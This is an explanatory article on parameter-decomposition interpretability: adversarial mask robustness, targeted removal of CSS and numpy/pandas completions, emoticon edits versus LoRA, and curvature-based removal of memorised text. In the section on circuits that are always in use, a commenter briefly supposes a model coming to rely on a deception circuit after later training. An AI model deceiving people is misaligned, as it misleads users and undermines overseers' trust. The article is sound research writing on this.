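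$$\text{random choice: } \varepsilon\sqrt{k}, \qquad \text{worst choice: } \varepsilon k.$$

The gap widens as the number of circuits increases. It looks even wider in KL divergence, where a tenfold difference between small shifts becomes roughly a hundredfold difference.

If 100 circuits were chosen at random, their effects would all have the same sign about once in $10^{30}$ tries. But the search can use the gradient to find which way each circuit pushes the output, and so which circuits to remove. Ablating any one circuit in this network could therefore be almost perfectly specific on its own, even though removing a carefully chosen combination would destroy the output.

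### Is the damage only noise?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that full robustness is too strict for this reason. They want to call such idle circuits unneeded, since the network isn't really using them, but an unconstrained search would not let them. So they make the search use the same $r_c$ for all texts in a batch. A combination tuned to the noise on one input should then have little effect on the others, whereas a systematic flaw in the decomposition should show up on many inputs at once.

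On one token, half of the idle circuits push a given output up. If the sign of a circuit's effect is independent from token to token, only a quarter push it up on both of two tokens, and about one in a thousand on all of ten. With enough tokens, no combination of circuits is bad for all of them.

Random-matrix theory gives a rough limit. If $N$ circuits contribute independent noise on each of $T$ tokens, the worst shared choice increases the average squared shift, compared with a random choice of the same size, by a factor of at most about

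$$\left(1 + \sqrt{N/T}\right)^2.$$

The evaluation used 65,536 tokens. With 9,972 pieces, the factor is 1.9. Counting all 38,912 pieces in the initial decomposition, most of which ended up doing almost nothing, raises it to only 3.1.

The measured increase was far larger. The divergence was 0.24 under random masks on a random selection of the matrices, more than three times that after 20 search steps, and nearly 170 times that after 320. The baseline isn't perfectly comparable, and the limit applies only to small shifts, whereas errors can compound through four layers. Still, independent noise seems unable to explain most of the damage.

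Many of the errors must therefore have something in common across tokens. One possible cause is that the importance estimates are wrong, and some pieces counted as idle do contribute to the output on many inputs. Another is that activations share a large constant part, so an idle piece that reads some of it adds the same small error at every token. Either would be a systematic flaw that shared masks are meant to expose. Bushnaq and colleagues write that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and suspect that much higher robustness is achievable.

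The test is stricter than it has to be because it masks rank-one pieces separately, and a whole subnetwork may consist of several. If the two pieces that add 3 and −3 belong to the same subnetwork, there is no reason to remove just one of them, but the search can do so unless their importance is 1. Bushnaq's group say it's unclear whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

### When would a real edit resemble the worst case?

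If full robustness is too much to ask, the 2026 paper suggests that a decomposition should withstand the combinations of ablations that people might realistically perform, on the inputs they care about. It doesn't claim that this practical standard is fully satisfying. For example, an editor who wants to erase some of a model's knowledge of biology might remove pieces that matter in biology texts but not elsewhere. This combination is very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated input. If it did, the edited model would behave strangely on that input and normally on the rest.

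This argument is convincing for inputs that have nothing to do with biology. It is weaker for neighbouring subjects, because the editor's choice isn't random with respect to them. Pieces used for biology may have similar read directions, so a text on medicine or chemistry might excite many of them slightly and in the same way. If the noise from any two removed pieces has a correlation $\rho$, the typical shift is

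$$\varepsilon\sqrt{k\,\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big)}.$$

For 100 pieces, each with noise of size 0.032, a correlation of 0.1 raises the shift from 0.32 to 1.06. This is about a third of the worst case, but slightly larger than a signal of size 1.

An edited model also has to process a great many inputs from users, whereas the search in VPD looks for bad masks on a fixed set of inputs. If the shift on a typical token is 0.32 and shifts follow a normal distribution, the largest shift among a million tokens will be about 1.6. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) took three published circuits, each supposed to explain how a language model performs one task. They replaced the activity outside each circuit and searched for the inputs on which the output changed most. On those inputs, two of the three circuits failed to behave like the full model. An editor could use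 the same kind of search after choosing which pieces to remove.

Removing many subnetworks together most closely resembles the worst case when an optimiser chooses which ones to remove, because it can exploit the same accumulated noise. An optimiser makes this choice whenever researchers prune a network to find the smallest circuit that still gives the right answer. If it only has to preserve the output with everything outside the circuit removed, it can choose removals whose errors cancel.

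Bushnaq and colleagues pruned their model on the prompt `< u , v >` and found that such circuits can be fragile. When the pruning only had to work with the importance values used as masks, 14 pieces were enough to predict the closing bracket after `v`. The same 14 pieces failed completely when a search could choose harmful masks for the other pieces. When they asked why the model also predicts a closing bracket after `u`, which looks like an easier question, pruning against harmful masks left 162 pieces. They still think the small circuit identifies some of the main pathways, but it is a very incomplete account of the computation. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) raises a similar concern, with evidence that circuits pruned from transformers in which most weights are zero don't match the models' real computations.

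An optimiser can also choose the masks. In *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a 2026 post written at the interpretability company Goodfire, gradient descent adjusted the masks of 16 pieces in the same language model to destroy its ability to predict German while preserving English. When nothing in the training protected other languages, the edit often severely damaged French, Spanish and Italian too. Adjusting just the one piece whose label mentioned German and no other language mostly spared French and Spanish but still damaged Italian.

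Most of the 16 pieces had labels about foreign languages in general, so changing them should affect French, and accumulated noise probably isn't the main reason for that damage. The experiment does show another way a practical edit can leave the tested region. VPD's training and evaluation cover only masks from 0 to 1, but the single mask ended up either below 0, which reverses the piece, or far above 1, which amplifies it. Even a perfect score on the adversarial test would not have been direct evidence about either edit.

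### Circuits that are always in use

All of these methods look for pieces that most inputs don't need. In an online discussion of VPD, one commenter doubted that the most important circuits fit this description. For instance, a circuit that helps a model deceive people might be needed at perhaps one in 10,000 tokens during pretraining, but much more often if later training made the model rely on deception. One of VPD's developers replied that the method can also find pieces in constant use. It had captured how an attention layer attends to the previous token in two pieces, which the model uses at practically every token. But the developer agreed that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if every token used all of them.

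The penalty on importance explains why. Suppose a matrix contains two rank-one circuits that tokens use independently. A correct decomposition has one piece for each circuit. In a mixed decomposition, both pieces contain some of each circuit, so a token that uses either circuit needs both pieces.

| Share of tokens that use each circuit | Pieces needed per token, correct | Pieces needed per token, mixed | Saving |
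|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 | 0.079 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |

The average piece in the decomposed language model is needed at 2.1% of tokens, and at that rate the incentive to separate circuits is strong. The incentive is still positive at 99%, so the method should be able to separate the two circuits in principle, as the developer also argued. In practice, training errors might easily obscure a saving of 1%. There is no incentive if every token uses both circuits, or if the two are always used together.

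VPD includes a second penalty that grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a piece is needed. Bushnaq's group added it because some pieces seemed to serve two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activation pointed along the read direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way. Ablating such a piece would affect inputs that use either computation. The penalty is larger for one piece needed at half of all tokens than for two pieces combined that are each needed at a quarter.

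In the toy network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, the output matrix is in constant use because it carries the results of all the neurons. SPD split it into 50 pieces that are important together on almost any input. Bushnaq and colleagues treat them as a single component and say that the individual pieces needn't correspond to anything in particular. An earlier method had split the same matrix into 100 parts, roughly one per function. They now think that split was wrong and resulted from a poorly chosen setting. SPD produced a similar false split when its penalty on importance was too high. The later paper attributes most of that problem to masks that could fall slightly below 0.

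## Can a computation be removed from a language model without side effects?

Vigouroux and Sharkey removed a small computation from a language model by deleting some pieces of its weights. The model could no longer complete "import numpy as" with "np", but its predictions on other text hardly changed. They only partly succeeded in doing the same for CSS.

Both experiments use targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), which splits up only the weights that a chosen set of inputs uses. The largest language model with a full decomposition at the time had four layers and 28 million weights outside its embeddings. Fully decomposing a much larger model would take a lot of computing power and might not work, but removing one behaviour requires only the pieces that produce it.

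### Why the target alone isn't enough

The obvious shortcut is to run an ordinary decomposition on only the inputs of interest. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, used Stochastic Parameter Decomposition in roughly this way to locate subcomponents for particular concepts in GPT-2 small. But a decomposition run on a narrow set of inputs does not constrain how its subcomponents behave on other inputs.

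Suppose a matrix computes $3x_1 + 5x_2$, so its weights are (3, 5), and $x_2$ is 0 in every target input. We would like to split the weights into (3, 0) and (0, 5), but (3, 40) and (0, −35) also add up to (3, 5), and the two splits behave identically on the target inputs. On an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, the full matrix outputs 5. If we delete the first piece, the output is still 5 with the first split but becomes −35 with the second.

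Vigouroux and Sharkey saw this happen in a version of the five-feature toy network. When feature 2 was the only input, an ordinary decomposition produced a piece with the right encoder weights for feature 2 but arbitrary weights for the other four features. It also produced many pieces that feature 2 didn't need, with non-zero weights for the other features, much like the (0, −35) above.

In a language model, nearly every direction can be like $x_2$. The prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" have three tokens each and share the first, so at any one matrix they produce at most five different activation vectors, which span at most five dimensions. A model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings typically has layers 768 dimensions wide, which leaves at least 763 dimensions in which we can learn nothing about the pieces from these two prompts.

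### A catch-all for everything else

tPD therefore trains on two streams of data. One contains the target inputs, and the other is ordinary text from the model's original training distribution. Each weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = \sum_i m_i\, u_i v_i^\top + m_\Delta \Big(W - \sum_i u_i v_i^\top\Big),$$

where the bracket is a catch-all component, $\Delta$, containing whatever is left of the original weights after subtracting the pieces. If all the masks are 1, the pieces cancel and $W'$ is exactly $W$. Vigouroux and Sharkey treat the two streams differently:

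- On target inputs, an adversarial search chooses the masks and can remove any share of $\Delta$, along with any pieces that the input supposedly doesn't need. The pieces therefore have to produce the right output without help from the catch-all.
- On other text, $\Delta$ stays fully in place. Each piece gets a random mask between its causal importance and 1, and the output again has to stay the same.

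Training penalises causal importance on both streams, with twice the weight on the other text. A computation that the target never uses incurs no penalty in $\Delta$, so training favours putting it there.

The second stream also discourages pieces like (3, 40). With $\Delta = (0, -35)$, shrinking that piece would ruin the output whenever $x_2$ isn't 0. Training could mark the piece as needed on all those inputs and incur a penalty each time, or avoid the penalty by moving the 40 towards 0.

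In the toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three inputs. tPD found exactly the three corresponding pieces of the input matrix, and their importance stayed low on the other inputs. Training took about 500 steps, compared with about 2,500 for a full decomposition.

### Can the model forget CSS?

For the CSS experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey used the same four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had fully decomposed. They targeted CSS code from the model's training data and removed the comments so that the decomposition wouldn't include the parts of the model that process plain English. tPD used about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and returned 1,638 subcomponents, about 90 of which are needed for a typical CSS token.

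They first kept only these pieces and removed the catch-all. The KL divergence from the original model was about 0.6 on CSS, and at least 2 on English Wikipedia text and every other programming language they tested. This means the tokens that the original model would predict kept, as a geometric average, about 55% of their probability on CSS and at most 14% elsewhere. On English, the stripped-down model tended to predict "the" over and over, and on Python it predicted "count".

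The good result on CSS is not very surprising, because the training included a loss for exactly this configuration, with every piece in place and no catch-all. The collapse on other languages is not very surprising either, since discarding most of a model would usually ruin its performance on Python. The collapse shows that the CSS pieces alone aren't enough for Python, but testing whether the full model uses them for Python requires removing them from it.

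The model also uses many of the 1,638 pieces on other text. CSS has numbers, line breaks and repeated words, as do most other kinds of text, so a model has little need for separate weights to handle them in CSS. Deleting all 1,638 would damage much more than CSS, so Vigouroux and Sharkey ruled it out.

Their toy network shows that a piece found by targeted decomposition can be impossible to remove without side effects. Between the encoder and the decoder, the network has a matrix that passes the two hidden dimensions on unchanged. When feature 2 was the target, tPD returned one piece of this matrix, which maps feature 2's embedding to itself. But all five features pass through the matrix and their embeddings overlap, so the other features use this piece too. If we add such a matrix to the idealised pentagon network, deleting the piece for feature 2 has the same effect as deleting a direction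 from the activations, which almost wipes out the outputs for two of the other features.

Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore shortlisted pieces that were often active on CSS and rarely on general text. (They couldn't insist on "never", because the general text includes some CSS.) Three of the pieces they describe are:

- one that helps predict the hyphen after a keyword;
- one that helps predict units such as "px" and "%" after a number;
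- one that is active on indentation in CSS but not on indentation in Python.

Subtracting such pieces one at a time worsened the model's predictions on CSS and left its predictions on the other languages essentially unchanged. The indentation piece is the most interesting of the three because indentation looks much the same in both languages. Vigouroux and Sharkey conjecture that these pieces also encode some information about whether the text is CSS, but leave the mechanism to future work.

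The researchers also sensibly looked for side effects in the inputs, out of 100 random ones, on which a piece was most often active. The hyphen piece was active in some HTML and Python files, but those files contained snippets of CSS. A comparison that sorts text by file language would count those effects as off-target, so it slightly understates how specific the piece is.

These results are for single pieces, however, and a model without its piece for units can presumably still write most of a style sheet. Vigouroux and Sharkey don't report deleting the whole shortlist at once, so nobody has shown that this model can lose CSS and keep everything else. The small side effects of many deletions might add up, as they did under the adversarial masks, or the model might keep much of its CSS ability because the shared pieces do most of that computation. A preliminary check also suggested that some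 redundant CSS mechanisms had ended up in the catch-all.

### Erasing "np" and "pd"

The Python experiment had a much narrower target dataset of only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey ran the experiment first on the four-layer model and then on a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding weights, about the size of GPT-2 small.

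The model uses partly different weights even for two prompts this similar. In the four-layer model, tPD found 77 pieces for the two prompts together. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model again for each prompt separately, 18 of the 77 had a strong match only in the "numpy" decomposition, 19 only in the "pandas" one, 32 in both, and eight in neither.

In the 12-layer model, tPD found 248 pieces. Vigouroux and Sharkey ablated each one and measured the KL divergence on both prompts. Some pieces mattered only for "numpy", some only for "pandas", and the rest for both. Every piece mattered for at least one of the two, because anything that matters for neither ends up in the catch-all.

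They then measured each piece's effect on general text, using the 99th percentile of the divergence. Some of the pieces needed for both prompts also had large effects on this text, including pieces that are active at the beginning of every line. Deleting everything that "import numpy as" uses would also damage the model's output on those lines. The pieces that mattered for only one prompt were highly specific to it.

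Deleting the "numpy" pieces completely suppressed the completion "np", and deleting the "pandas" pieces did the same for "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey report a divergence below 0.01 on other text. Changing the probabilities of two words from 50% each to 57% and 43% gives a divergence of 0.01, so a user would be unlikely to notice a change this small.

Without the second data stream and the catch-all, the same experiment produced pieces that reproduced the target outputs correctly, but deleting any of them had heavy side effects on general text. This is the (3, 40) problem in a real language model. The fault lay in how the method had divided the weights, so heavy side effects don't always come from the model. Someone who had run only the target-only version could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model's knowledge of "np" was entangled with everything else it does.

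### Making numpy "pd"

Deleting a piece of the model can remove the answer "np" without showing what that piece contributed. The piece might have supplied "np" itself, or only a general signal that an abbreviation comes next. To distinguish these possibilities, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the pieces' outputs.

Call the "numpy" piece $u_1 v_1^\top$ and the "pandas" piece $u_2 v_2^\top$. On its own prompt, each piece reads some amount of its direction $v$ from the activations, which we can call $a_1$ and $a_2$. The pieces then write $a_1 u_1$ and $a_2 u_2$. The edit keeps the read directions, exchanges the write directions, and rescales them by the ratio of the two amounts:

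$$u_1 v_1^\top \;\to\; \frac{a_2}{a_1}\, u_2 v_1^\top, \qquad u_2 v_2^\top \;\to\; \frac{a_1}{a_2}\, u_1 v_2^\top.$$

After the swap, the first piece writes $a_2 u_2$ on "import numpy as", which is what the second piece used to write on "import pandas as". If $u_1$ and $u_2$ had carried the same general signal, the swap would have made little difference.

Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two pairs of pieces, all in the same layer. One pair was in the part of the attention that copies information from the library's name to the word "as", and the other was in the output matrix of the MLP, the block of neurons that follows the attention. The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". They did so inside natural code as well as on the bare prompts, although the target data contained only the bare prompts.

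They picked the pairs in advance and tried no others, so the two successes weren't selected from a larger set of attempts. But they picked those pairs for being highly specific to one prompt, which made them the most promising candidates, so we can't tell from these results how often a swap would work for a typical piece.

The side effects of swapping were small, though Vigouroux and Sharkey make a weaker claim about them than about those of deletion. On most tokens of general text, the KL divergence stayed below 0.1, which corresponds to two words going from 50% each to 71% and 29%. Swapping should have somewhat larger side effects than deletion. If a piece picks up a stray amount $r$ of its read direction on unrelated text, deleting it removes $r u_1$, whereas swapping removes $r u_1$ and adds a similar amount of $u_2$. If the two write directions are orthogonal and equally long, and $a_1$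 and $a_2$ are equal, the squared size of the disturbance doubles, and the KL divergence roughly doubles too.

Predictions also stayed essentially the same where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" in unrelated contexts. The swap changed only the link from the library's name to its abbreviation in an import statement, and left intact the other computations that lead the model to predict "np". That is excellent for editing this link, but the swap would fail to make the model forget the abbreviation altogether.

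### How much of this did the training guarantee?

tPD comes close to training for the "little effect on others" half of the specificity hypothesis, because it repeatedly shrinks the pieces that general text supposedly doesn't need and requires the output to stay the same. Harmless deletions on text from the same source are therefore partly a check that the training worked.

Training can change how tPD divides the model's weights, but not the weights themselves, so it only partly explains why the computation behind "np" can be deleted harmlessly. If other text had depended on every weight behind "np", no division would have allowed a harmless deletion. tPD does return pieces with large side effects when the model shares them, as with the pieces used at the start of every line.

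tPD doesn't train directly for the other half, a strong effect on the relevant inputs. It requires the pieces to be *sufficient* for the target output when the rest of the weights are gone, which is different from requiring the output to fail when the pieces are gone. The model might have had a second route to "np" in the catch-all, and then deleting the pieces would have changed little. The loss of the completion is therefore real evidence, and so is the swap, since nothing in the training asked for pieces whose write directions could be exchanged.

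Low side effects alone are weak evidence of a separate subnetwork. A sceptic might argue that one can find a specific edit in almost any network without finding a part of it. For example, if some direction in the activations appears only after "import numpy as", one could add a new rank-one piece that reads this direction and writes something that suppresses "np". The edit would be perfectly specific, but the piece would have played no role in the original model. *SCALPEL* (2026) deliberately takes a related approach, training low-rank weight changes to remove one capability while leaving others intact.

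The pieces from tPD have more going for them than such an edit, because they can also produce the completion by themselves. They were also fairly reproducible. Two runs on the four-layer model from different random starting points found similar pieces, with especially close agreement on what they read. Two full decompositions of the same model had agreed less, with average cosine similarities of about 0.5 between matched directions. (Two runs that look for 77 pieces do have less to disagree about than two runs that look for 10,000.)

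But runs can match closely even when the pieces aren't the smallest parts. In the full decomposition of the four-layer model, the two Python prompts activate 1,708 pieces, not 77. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute much of the difference to merging. If two pieces of one matrix are always active together and in the same proportion on the target data, tPD can replace them with a single piece. To remove just one of them, an editor needs target data that includes cases where only one is active or their proportion changes.

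That requirement is easy to meet for an import statement, which always consists of the same few tokens. A fact about the world can be worded in many different ways, and an editor would need target data that covers them while leaving out related facts that should be kept. Vigouroux and Sharkey call their Python example a relatively easy target for this reason, and expect removing world knowledge to take more work. Their paper appeared at a workshop, and its largest model is very small by current standards.

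### Larger models

Later work has tried deletions in models up to about a hundred times as large, with less encouraging results for VPD, the adversarial method that tPD builds on. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They compared VPD with their own method, ASPD, which ties each piece to a feature of the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the whole model's.

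To measure side effects, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They picked a target feature, deleted the pieces that seemed to affect it most, and calculated the target's share of the total change across all features. They also divided this share by the share they got from deleting the same number of randomly chosen pieces, so a value of 1 means the deletion was no more specific than a random one.

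| Model | VPD: share on target | VPD: relative to random | ASPD: share on target | ASPD: relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.7% | 0.9 | 4.0% | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.4% | 0.5 | 1.3% | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 2.0% | 0.9 | 5.3% | 6.7 |

On this measure, deleting carefully chosen VPD pieces was no more precise than deleting random ones. ASPD did better, but even in its best result, about 95% of the change fell on features other than the target. Comparing each method with random deletion also overstates ASPD's lead. On Qwen, the figures imply that random deletion put about 2.2% of the change on the target with VPD but only 0.8% with ASPD, and this lower baseline raises ASPD's ratio of chosen to random deletion. The share of the change that chosen deletions put on the target was 2.7 times as large with ASPD as with VPD.

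Cao and colleagues measured the changes only at tokens where the target feature was active, so the table doesn't show a failed replication of the Python experiment. An edit that altered twenty features at those tokens and nothing anywhere else would score poorly, even though it would affect only the relevant inputs. Cao and colleagues also didn't measure how much the model's predictions changed.

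The VPD pieces may also have been bad ones. Cao and colleagues gave a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The success rate for VPD was 20% on Gemma and 22% on Qwen, compared with 62% and 57% for ASPD. If nobody can tell what a piece responds to, the decomposition has probably failed, and deleting its pieces reveals little about whether the model's computations are separable. Cao and colleagues ran the VPD baseline themselves, on single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all the matrices of their model together. Cao and colleagues also tried several variations in VPD's favour, including a stricter threshold for counting a piece as active, but VPD still did poorly on the two larger models.

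They cite tPD but didn't test it. In a model with 85 million weights, adding tPD's second data stream reduced the side effects from heavy to negligible. Repeating that comparison on a model like Qwen, and measuring how much its predictions change on unrelated text, would be far more informative about tPD than the results for VPD.

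## Does editing a subnetwork cause fewer side effects than fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can also change one behaviour without affecting others, if the training penalises unwanted changes. Editing a subnetwork is worth doing only if it does this better or with less data. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the two on a small task, completing emoticons. Their hand-made edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples also worked and had fewer side effects.

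### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

The aim was to make a four-layer language model predict the letter "o" after the first character of any emoticon, so that `:)` would become `:o`. A rule based only on tokens, such as "after a colon, predict o", would ruin the predictions after colons, semicolons, equals signs and the letter X everywhere else they appear. The edit therefore has to depend on the hidden activations, which differ between a colon in an emoticon and a colon before a list.

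VPD, their adversarial decomposition method, had found six subcomponents that are active on the first characters of emoticons and hardly active elsewhere, even on the same characters. All six belong to the matrix that writes the MLP's output in the third layer. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one of them. If it reads from the direction $v_c$ and writes to $u_c$, the new matrix is

$$W' = W - \Big(u_c + \alpha \frac{d_o}{\lVert d_o \rVert}\Big) v_c^\top.$$

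Here $W$ is the original matrix. Subtracting $u_c v_c^\top$ deletes the old subcomponent, and the other term puts in one with the same read direction and a new write direction. $d_o$ is the unembedding direction for "o", meaning that the logit for "o" rises as the final activations move along it. Dividing by its length keeps only the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. (The captions to their plots describe adding the new direction to the old one, but the formula removes the old one.)

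The new piece pushes the model towards "o" on emoticons, despite the minus sign in front of the bracket. This subcomponent's reading, $v_c^\top x$, is negative on emoticons, so the two minus signs cancel. With $\alpha = 3$ and a reading of −2, for example, the new piece adds $-3 \times -2 = 6$ units towards "o".

On an unrelated token with a stray reading of 0.1, the same piece writes 0.3 units away from "o". Doubling $\alpha$ doubles this disturbance and roughly quadruples the KL divergence it causes. The intended effect can't keep growing in the same way, because once "o" has a probability of 95%, increasing $\alpha$ can add at most 5 percentage points.

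### An adapter trained for the same job

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) for the same matrix. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns an addition to them,

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $A$ reads $r$ directions from the incoming activations and $B$ writes $r$ directions to the output. The product usually starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect when training begins. For a matrix with $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs, the two factors have $r(d_{in} + d_{out})$ trainable numbers, a count that *ChainDoRA* (2026) tries to reduce further. A matrix with 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, and a rank-one adapter for it has only 3,840.

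Each training example was a character where the chosen subcomponent was needed, with the 20 tokens before and after it. The loss rewarded a high probability of "o" right after that character and penalised KL divergence from the original model on the other tokens, with weight $\lambda$. Bushnaq and colleagues varied $\lambda$ for the adapters and $\alpha$ for the hand edit, then plotted the probability of "o" against their two off-target averages, one for nearby tokens and one for the whole dataset.

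With ten examples, the adapters did better than the hand edit on nearby tokens but worse on text in general. With 947 examples, they did better on both.

The hand edit is a rank-one change to the matrix, so an adapter of any rank can represent it exactly. With enough of the right data, training that finds a good solution should therefore do at least as well. The hand edit could do better when data are scarce, and the ten-example result fits this. Ten examples contain about 400 other tokens, compared with about 38,000 in the 947 examples, and 400 tokens can't cover most of the ways an adapter might change the model's output on unrelated text.

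But someone with only ten emoticons could still apply the penalty to millions of tokens of ordinary text, rather than 400, because it requires only the original model's predictions and no labels. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) trains adapters with a similar term, which preserves the original model's predictions on a separate set of prompts. An adapter trained on ten emoticons and plenty of ordinary text might well have beaten the hand edit on both measures, so the hand edit's one win is weak evidence.

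The choice of target also favored the hand edit. The test counts a character as relevant only if this particular subcomponent is needed there. Some emoticons may depend on the other five subcomponents instead. If an adapter turns those into surprised faces too, its off-target score gets worse, even though the editor wanted that change.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the experiment very preliminary and the example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for them, which may not be true of most behaviours. But they used the first interpretable edit they tried, and a better one may exist. Some of the side effects may occur because the model's last layer, which comes after the edited one, also processes the new output. The researchers suggest looking for a write direction that still raises "o" but disturbs the last layer as little as possible.

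They see more promise for such edits where labelled data are hard to get, or where people want to understand the edit. The emoticon edit is easy to describe because it keeps the trigger and changes the output. A trained adapter can't be described this way until someone works out what it reads and writes. The argument about labels is also reasonable, since a decomposition needs none, but it doesn't necessarily favour editing by hand. In this experiment, the subcomponent was used to select the examples for the adapters. An editor with a decomposition but no labels could select examples the same way and train an adapter on them, which would probably work better than rewriting the subcomponent.

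### Deleting memorised text by its curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried a much broader edit to stop a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, from reciting passages of its training data.

The edit deletes directions in which the loss has little curvature when averaged over a lot of text. The loss on a single memorised passage is very sharply curved in some directions, but these directions differ between passages, so their curvature is small on average. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 on one text in a thousand and 0 on all the others. Its average curvature is 0.1, which is lower than the average of 1 for a direction that every text uses with a curvature of 1.

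To estimate curvature, they used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix, it finds directions $v_j$ in the incoming activations and $u_i$ in the gradients at the output. The curvature along the rank-one direction $u_i v_j^\top$ is then approximately

$$\lambda_i\,\mu_j,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the mean squared activation along $v_j$, and $\lambda_i$ is the mean squared gradient along $u_i$. A direction is therefore flat if text rarely activates what it reads, or if the loss rarely depends on what it writes. Merullo and colleagues rewrote each matrix as a sum of such pieces, kept the most curved ones until they accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this to two MLP matrices in each of three layers.

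They compared this with BalancedSubnet, which trains a mask over individual MLP weights to raise the loss on a set of memorised passages while keeping it low on other text. The table shows the percentage of passages that each model still reproduced word for word, followed by its percentage accuracy on several abilities.

| | Original | Trained mask | Curvature edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recites held-out training passages | 99.9 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
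| Recites historical quotations | 99.9 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 61.0 | 44.7 |
| Factual questions from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 77.9 | 59.8 |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 80.4 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 75.6 | 81.2 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 84.0 | 66.4 | 83.2 |

Whether the curvature edit did better on the quotations, which neither method had used, depends on the goal. Forgetting them is a success if the goal is to stop the model from reciting in general, and Merullo and colleagues mostly treat it as one. But if only a given set of passages should be removed, forgetting the quotations is a side effect, and the trained mask causes less of it. In an appendix, Merullo and colleagues take this view too, describing the quotations as a check on "whether methods preserve non-target knowledge".

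Of the unrelated abilities, arithmetic declined the most. On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Factual recall also declined, especially for rare facts. Accuracy at naming who runs a company fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed. Logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions from a provided text were mostly unaffected.

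The trained mask had different side effects. Besides doing worse on sports questions, the masked model's accuracy at sorting words fell from 13.6% to 0.4%, and it sometimes produced nonsense on harmless prompts. Given "The opposite of up is", it answered "down" and then repeated the word "measure". But on the eleven general benchmarks with comparable figures, its accuracy fell by only 2.5 points on average, compared with 6.4 for the curvature edit.

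Merullo and colleagues speculate that arithmetic and factual recall, like memorised passages, rely on specialised directions in weight space. Their results fit the idea of sparse computations. Any computation that few inputs need has a low average curvature, whether it recites a poem or adds three numbers. A specific edit would have to separate rare computations from each other, but this edit can only separate them from common ones.

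Curvature may not be essential. A simpler edit, which deletes the smallest singular values of the weight matrices without using any text, left 17.5% of the quotations and 3.0% of the training passages, almost the same as the curvature edit. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where 27.7% of the quotations survived the curvature edit and 39.6% survived the simpler one.

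*CrispEdit* (2026) instead edits only along flat directions, those with low curvature, to preserve the model's other capabilities. The arithmetic result suggests that if the text used to measure curvature contains little arithmetic, the directions that arithmetic needs will look flat, and an edit could overwrite them.

### What would make the comparison fair?

A weak edit always looks specific, so a comparison should match the intended effect and then measure the side effects. The emoticon plots allow this by showing the hand edit and the adapters at the same probability of "o". Merullo and colleagues instead roughly matched the damage to general text, measured by perplexity (the exponential of the average loss), and compared how much recitation remained. This is also sound in principle, but perplexity was a poor measure of the damage. The curvature edit had slightly lower perplexity than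 the trained mask, 22.8 against 23.6, although it lowered the score on arithmetic word problems by 3.5 times as many points.

The off-target test therefore has to measure specific abilities as well as performance on average text, and some of those abilities should be close to the target. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests adapters trained on arithmetic word problems with 72 probes at varying distances from that task. An ordinary adapter kept only 44% of the original model's accuracy on harder mathematics, while another, trained on corrupted reasoning and then compressed, kept 97%. A control with an update of matching size indicated that size alone doesn't explain the gap. Two adapters for the same task can have very different side effects, so comparing an edit with just one of them doesn't show that the edit is better than fine-tuning in general.

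The comparison also depends on the kind of fine-tuning. In a reinforcement learning experiment from *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning and left the embedding and output layers unchanged. An edit could have fewer side effects than full fine-tuning but more than LoRA.

Some comparisons include no fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues, for example, compared their deletions with random ones. When they targeted up to 50 features at once in Qwen-3-8B, their method was 11.1 times as precise as random deletion, and VPD was 0.8 times as precise. This helps in choosing between decomposition methods, but an adapter trained to change the same features might have been more precise than either.

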